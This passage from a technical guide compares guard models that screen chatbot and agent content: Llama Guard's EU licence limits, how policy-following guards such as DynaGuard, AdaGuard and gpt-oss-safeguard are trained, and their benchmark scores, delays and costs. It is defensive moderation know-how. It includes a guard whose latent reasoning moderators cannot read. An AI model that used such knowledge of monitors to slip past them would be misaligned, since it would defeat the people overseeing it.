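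A deployer that fine-tunes an already adapted model may have to comply with two licences. For example, a deployer that fine-tunes the NemoGuard weights on Hugging Face has to comply with both NVIDIA's open model licence and the Llama 3.1 licence.

### Llama Guard 4 in the European Union

An EU company probably has no licence to run Llama Guard 4. Meta distributes the model under the Llama 4 licence, and the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the usual rights to "any multimodal models included in Llama 4" from people who live in the EU and companies with their principal place of business there. NVIDIA's page for Llama Guard 4 describes it as multimodal because it accepts both images and text. Meta doesn't appear to have said whether the restriction covers Llama Guard 4, but nothing in the wording exempts it. Using the model only for text probably makes no difference, since the restriction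 applies to the model, whatever the input.

Meta's FAQ describes several exceptions:

- A company based outside the EU may sell a product containing the model to customers in the EU.
- It may also have developers in an EU office work with the model.
- An EU affiliate of that company may not take part in developing or distributing the product.
- People in the EU may use a finished product that contains the model.

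It's less clear whether an EU company may send its customers' messages to a copy of Llama Guard 4 hosted elsewhere. The company might count as an end user of the hosting service, or as a developer building the model into its own product. Meta gives an email address for licensing questions, and an EU deployer should get a written answer before relying on either reading.

Durner reported in *Multi-modal Llama EU availability* that Hugging Face blocked EU access to Meta's multimodal models when Llama 3.2 came out. A copy or compressed version from another account may be easier to download, but its uploader can't grant rights that Meta has withheld. Llama Guard 3 8B and 1B are safer choices for an EU deployer to adapt because they accept only text, so the multimodal restriction doesn't apply to them.

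## When a different model is the better choice

Some policies remain too hard for Llama Guard even after a deployer has rewritten the prompt, reset the threshold and fine-tuned the weights. Others change too often for the deployer to fine-tune the model on each version. In either case, the deployer can put the policy in the prompt of a general instruction-tuned model and ask for a verdict, or use a policy-following guard. This is a guard model trained on many different policies so that it applies whichever one the prompt contains.

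A general model is easier to try because many deployers already run one. On the financial policy, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct missed far fewer violations than Llama Guard 3 8B. Policy-following guards are meant to provide the same flexibility with a smaller model.

### How developers train a policy-following guard

*DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) addresses business rules that ordinary guard models don't cover. It cites Air Canada, which had to honour refunds that its chatbot had offered by mistake. None of Llama Guard's default categories covers refunds. The researchers wrote about 500 rules by hand, used general-purpose models to expand them to 5,000, and combined those into 40,000 policies. One rule forbids discounts, and another allows returns only for orders from the last 60 days.

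GPT-4o labelled each of DynaGuard's training conversations against one rule at a time, because general models judge best when given a single rule. DynaGuard has to reach the same verdict when given the whole policy at once. Human reviewers checked a sample of the training labels and agreed with 92.6% of them.

Training then had two stages. In the first, the team fine-tuned the model on 80,000 examples, half with custom policies and half from ordinary safety datasets. A third of the examples included written reasoning before the verdict. The second stage was reinforcement learning on 11,000 examples, with a method called GRPO. The model writes several answers to the same example, a program scores them, and each answer gets an advantage:

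advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose the model writes eight answers. The six with the correct verdict get a reward of 1, and the other two get 0. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 0.58 and each wrong one has an advantage of −1.73. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero, so the model learns only from examples that it sometimes gets wrong.

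Hoover and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B, a small general model, on parts of this recipe. They tested it on WildGuard, an ordinary safety dataset, and on DynaBench, their own test of custom policies:

| Training | WildGuard F1 | DynaBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.0 | 26.7 |
| Ordinary safety data, with reasoning and reinforcement learning | 79.6 | 33.3 |
| Custom policies, verdicts only | 53.2 | 75.9 |
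| Custom policies, with reasoning and reinforcement learning | 68.0 | 75.4 |

The varied policies produced all of the improvement on DynaBench. Reasoning and reinforcement learning added nothing there, although they raised the WildGuard score by 15 points. A deployer that fine-tunes its own model should therefore start with varied policies, as in Augmented Policy Training, and add reasoning only if tests show a benefit.

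OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard comes in two sizes, 20b and 120b, and always reasons before giving its verdict. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes training it with reinforcement learning that rewards the model for matching human experts' judgments under a given policy. NVIDIA's Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B, built on Google's Gemma 3 4B, lets users turn reasoning on or off. To keep delays short, NVIDIA trained it on one-sentence explanations, with about 36,000 examples in total, according to NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Content-Safety-Reasoning-4B Overview*. Its policies can also be a single sentence, as in NVIDIA's example of a policy against investment advice and stock recommendations.

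Two unrelated papers from 2026 call their model AdaGuard. The September paper, *ADAGUARD* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026), concerns AI agents, which act through tools such as email or databases. The team created pairs of examples by changing the policy to reverse the verdict on the same record of an agent's actions, or by changing the actions under the same policy. These pairs include new permissions and exceptions, the kind of edit the cannabis seller needs. During reinforcement learning, the model receives the full reward only if it lists exactly the rules the agent violated. This stage changed accuracy on the team's own test only slightly, raising it from 88.4% to 89.5% for the 8B model and lowering it from 89.9% to 89.3% for the 4B model.

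In the October paper, *ADAGUARD*, Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues (2026) at Capital One trained a 4B model to reason only about rules that it predicts will be difficult. During training, they compared its verdicts with and without reasoning. The model gained 1.5 points when reasoning corrected an error and lost 1.25 when reasoning introduced one. Even near the end of training, reasoning corrected about 23% of the verdicts on which the model used it and changed about 17% from right to wrong.

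### Scores on unfamiliar policies

Three tests compare Llama Guard 3 with both alternatives:

| Test | Llama Guard 3 | Policy-following guard | General model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaBench, F1 | 13.1 | DynaGuard-8B: 73.1 | GPT-4o-mini: 70.1 |
| PolicyGuardBench, F1 | 59.5 | Latent Policy Guardrail: 77.9 | GPT-4o: 87.8 |
| Capital One's unseen policies, F1 averaged over both verdicts | 73.7 | Capital One's AdaGuard: 88.2 | Gemma 4 26B: 88.8 |

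Llama Guard's F1 of 13.1 on DynaBench means it flagged almost nothing. Its recall must have been about 7%. The test has 543 conversations, of which 267 are violations, so a program that flagged every conversation would have an F1 of 65.9. However, Hoover and colleagues gave Llama Guard a single category, "Policy Violations", to stand for policies with an average of 14 rules and as many as 91, and they report no results at a lower threshold. Their test is good evidence against giving Llama Guard a whole rulebook, but weaker evidence about adding one new category with a careful guideline.

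Li and colleagues report that Llama Guard scores 59.5 on PolicyGuardBench, a benchmark of rules for web agents. That is no better than answering "violation" every time, which scores 59.6.

The gap is much smaller on Capital One's test, probably because Kazemi Rad and colleagues wrote its policies from the categories of public safety datasets. WildGuard-7B, a guard model with fixed categories, scored 77.5, only two points below DynaGuard-8B. Evidently, a model can score well on this test by recognising ordinary harm.

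General models did better than the policy-following guards in two of the three tests, but their size matters. Qwen3-8B, the general model from which the DynaGuard team trained its 8B guard, scored only 60.7 on DynaBench.

OpenAI and NVIDIA don't include Llama Guard in their comparisons. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes an internal test in which a model must label each message correctly under several policies at once. The 20b model did so 43.6% of the time and the 120b model 46.3%, compared with 32.1% and 32.5% for the general models OpenAI built them from. The much larger gpt-5-thinking scored 43.2%.

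On public data, the 20b model had an F1 of 82.9 on OpenAI's moderation set and 79.9 on ToxicChat. Llama Guard 4 scored 73.9 and 43.3 on the same sets in Red Hat's compression tests. Red Hat used Meta's policy and OpenAI used its own, which may explain part of the gap.

### Who built the tests

Nearly all these models do best on a test that their own developers made. Feng and colleagues provide the clearest example, because they ran the same models on DynaBench and on AdaptiveSafety, their own test of agents' behaviour. The false positive rates below follow from the precision and recall they report:

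| Model | AdaptiveSafety accuracy | AdaptiveSafety false positive rate | DynaBench accuracy | DynaBench false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B (Feng and colleagues) | 89.5% | 3% | 76.8% | 21% |
| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 45% | 80.1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 42% | 83.1% | 9% |

AdaGuard-8B beats DynaGuard-8B by 25 points on AdaptiveSafety and loses to it by three on DynaBench. A deployer's policy will be new to both models, so each model's lower score is the safer estimate of how it will perform. Even a 9% false positive rate would make most flags wrong in a product where violations are rare.

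Latent Policy Guardrail (LPG), a 4B guard from Li and colleagues, also benefits from being tested on data similar to its training data. It averages 84.5% accuracy on two benchmarks, compared with 76.7% for DynaGuard-8B. Almost all of that lead comes from GuardSet-X (96.9% against 81.7%), and LPG's training data included other examples from that benchmark. On a modified DynaBench, which resembles the training data of both models, LPG scored 72.2% and DynaGuard-8B scored 71.8%.

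The DynaGuard and AdaGuard papers also should not count as separate confirmations of Llama Guard 3's weakness, because they share a researcher and data. Kazemi Rad worked on DynaGuard before AdaGuard, and both papers give identical scores for Llama Guard 3 on four ordinary safety datasets.

Zhang and colleagues also object that DynaBench rules such as "Never use emojis" test whether a chatbot followed style instructions, which is different from applying a safety policy. A few lines of code can find an emoji, but applying a bank's rule on impartial advice requires a judgment about meaning. The objection doesn't apply to all of DynaBench, since its rules on discounts and returns are ordinary company policy. A shop with many such rules can learn more from DynaBench than a bank whose policy mostly restricts advice.

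### Longer policies, exceptions and new terms

A model trained on many policies may still make little use of the one in its prompt. Li and colleagues removed the violated rules and tested whether models correctly switched their verdict to "safe". DynaGuard-8B did so in 36% of cases, while Qwen3-4B, a general model half its size, did so in 64%, and in 82% when it reasoned first. Reordering the rules cut DynaGuard-8B's accuracy from 81.7% to 74.2% but left that of Qwen3-4B with reasoning almost unchanged.

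To prevent this, Li and colleagues trained LPG with a different list of rules for every example. That may not have been enough, since LPG got all four verdicts right in only 1% of Sadhu and colleagues' crossed tests. Reordering the rules is an easy check for any deployer, because the correct verdicts stay the same.

SafePyramid, the benchmark from Zhang and colleagues, measures how performance changes as policies become more complicated. It comes from ByteDance, whose own general model finished fifth among the ten that the team tested on whole policies. Each conversation has three policies. The simplest has about 16 separate rules. The next has about 29, including exceptions that cancel a violation and conditions that create one. The hardest has about 33, rewritten with invented terms that the policy defines. The scores show how often each model listed exactly the rules that a conversation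 violated:

| Model | Prompt | Separate rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | One rule at a time | 37.5% | 28.4% | 5.2% |
| DynaGuard-8B | One rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

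When the prompt contained the whole policy, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b almost never found the right set of rules in cases involving exceptions. Its score rose from 2.0% to 42.3% when it checked one rule at a time, with the related parts of the policy included. A deployer can do the same by keeping each rule together with its exceptions and running the model once per rule, which means 29 runs per message for a 29-rule policy.

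These scores measure a stricter standard than most products need. A deployer that blocks every violation in the same way needs only a correct "unsafe" verdict, not the full list of violated rules. The average conversation in SafePyramid violates between five and seven rules, so the benchmark provides little evidence about false alarms on harmless conversations. Zhang and colleagues didn't test Llama Guard.

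Their error analysis is useful for writing test messages. Models often matched a keyword regardless of who had made the statement or whether the speaker had rejected it. For the bank, a good hard negative would be a reply in which the chatbot repeats a customer's claim about Goldman Sachs and then declines to compare the two banks.

### Accuracy against delay and cost

Kazemi Rad and colleagues timed Llama Guard 3 and its alternatives on four A100 GPUs. The F1 scores come from their own unseen policies, and AdaGuard here is Capital One's model:

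| Model | F1 | Seconds per message | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 73.7 | 0.83 | 3 |
| DynaGuard-8B, no reasoning | 79.6 | 2.34 | 58 |
| AdaGuard, no reasoning | 86.6 | 2.64 | 116 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88.8 | 3.91 | 121 |
| DynaGuard-8B, with reasoning | 79.4 | 6.73 | 151 |
| AdaGuard, reasoning on difficult rules | 88.2 | 7.45 | 669 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, low effort | 86.7 | 8.12 | 199 |
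| AdaGuard, reasoning on every rule | 88.2 | 11.55 | 1,069 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, high effort | 77.7 | 62.97 | 1,600 |

Longer reasoning was often a poor use of time. It didn't improve DynaGuard's F1, and gpt-oss-safeguard scored nine points lower at high effort than at low effort while taking almost eight times as long. Gemma 4 26B, a general model, was faster and slightly more accurate than AdaGuard with reasoning. AdaGuard's main advantage is that, as a 4B model, it needs much less memory.

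Slower models need more hardware. Handling 100,000 messages one at a time would take Llama Guard 3 23 hours on a machine like Capital One's, so one machine could keep up with that many a day. Gemma 4 would take 109 hours and need five machines, and gpt-oss-safeguard at low effort would take 226 hours and need ten. Servers can process many messages together, so the real numbers should be lower, but the slower models will still cost several times as much.

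LPG avoids most of the delay by not writing out its reasoning. It feeds its internal state back in as the next input, whereas a language model normally turns that state into a word first. It does this ten times, four for the user's intent and six for the relevant rules, and then writes a short verdict that lists the violated rules by number. Li and colleagues trained these steps to match the internal states of a model that reasons in words.

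On a single A100, LPG took 0.75 seconds per message, compared with 8.4 for Qwen3-4B with written reasoning and 0.24 without it. A version of LPG with no latent steps scored four points lower on the modified DynaBench, so the extra half second improves accuracy somewhat. However, a moderator can see which rule LPG cited but can't read its reasoning. These times can't be compared directly with Capital One's because the two teams used different hardware and messages.

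Whether reasoning helps also depends on the policy. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Model* (2026) lists F1 scores for nine kinds of custom policy, and turning reasoning on improved five of them and worsened three. The score rose from 0.72 to 0.83 for a game developer's policy but fell from 0.86 to 0.73 for a film producer's. This model, released in June 2026, replaces Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B for custom policies. The 4B model's average scores were 0.857 without reasoning and 0.868 with it. NVIDIA has deprecated its hosted version of the 4B model and tells users to switch, according to *nemotron-content-safety-reasoning-4b*, so the successor is the better starting point for a new project.

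OpenAI reduces the computing power its internal reasoning model uses by running small, fast classifiers first and sending the model only the content they select. OpenAI reports that safety reasoning still took up to 16% of total computing power in some recent launches. A deployer could use Llama Guard as the fast classifier. If it passed on 10% of messages to gpt-oss-safeguard at low effort, the average time per message would be 0.83 + 0.1 × 8.12, or about 1.6 seconds.

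This arrangement works only if the fast classifier has high recall, because the slower model never receives the violations that the fast one misses. For questions about competitors, the bank would need a very low threshold or a word list as its first filter. The bank could also let the chatbot answer immediately and run the slower check afterwards. The customer doesn't have to wait, but may see a forbidden reply before the product can remove it.

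### Reasons to keep Llama Guard

Llama Guard is a reasonable choice when a policy is close to Meta's default categories and false alarms are a serious problem. On the familiar Aegis policy, Llama Guard 3 8B's flags were correct more often than those of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. In the comparison by Kazemi Rad and colleagues, Llama Guard's F1 on XSTest was 88.8, compared with 87.3 for AdaGuard without reasoning and 89.4 for gpt-oss-safeguard at low effort.

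Keeping Meta's categories isn't a sufficient reason to choose Llama Guard. In Hoover and colleagues' tests, Llama Guard 3 averaged 72.1 on the six ordinary safety datasets, while DynaGuard-8B averaged 79.6 without reasoning. A deployer that keeps the categories but cares more about missed violations than false alarms should still test an alternative.

Llama Guard's short output also lets the deployer adjust the threshold for flagging content. A model that writes out its reasoning before its verdict tends to put nearly all its probability on that verdict, so moving the threshold changes little. Many products already support Llama Guard's prompt and category codes. Replacing it requires new code, new thresholds and a full round of tests, and a gain of two or three points on someone else's benchmark doesn't justify that work.

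An explanation is worth generating if a person or another system will use it. Hoover and colleagues gave DynaGuard's explanations to a chatbot so that it could correct its own replies, and the share of replies that followed instructions rose from 57.3% to 63.8%. With Llama Guard 3 in the same role, the share was 56.8%.

### Choosing a model to test

The licence and the type of content can rule out some models before any testing. gpt-oss-safeguard has a permissive Apache 2.0 licence, which avoids the problem that EU companies have with Llama Guard 4, but it accepts only text. Nemotron 3.5 accepts an image as well as a custom policy. A deployer whose users include teenagers can start with the policies in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), which are written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard.

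The choice of model depends as much on the number of labels as on the policy. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. A deployer with that many labels and a stable policy can use a fast model that doesn't need to reason. The times below are for hardware similar to Capital One's, and every row is for a deployer that has a labelled test set.

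| Policy | How often it changes | Labels for training | Time per message | What to test first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to Meta's categories | Rarely | None | Under 1 second | Llama Guard with an edited prompt and a new threshold |
| Close to Meta's categories | Rarely | About 2,000 | Under 1 second | Fine-tuned Llama Guard, against a general model fine-tuned on the same labels |
| Company rules unlike Meta's categories | Rarely | Tens of thousands | Under 1 second | A small general model, fine-tuned to give only the verdict |
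| Company rules with few exceptions | Monthly or more often | None | 2 to 4 seconds | A general model of about 26B, or DynaGuard-8B without reasoning |
| Company rules at high volume | Monthly or more often | None | About 2 seconds on average | A fast filter with high recall, then gpt-oss-safeguard on what it selects |
| Rules with many exceptions | Any | None | 8 seconds or more, or a check after the reply | gpt-oss-safeguard-120b or a large general model, one rule at a time |
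| Rules for an agent's actions | Any | None | Several seconds | A large general model, against the AdaGuard from Feng and colleagues |
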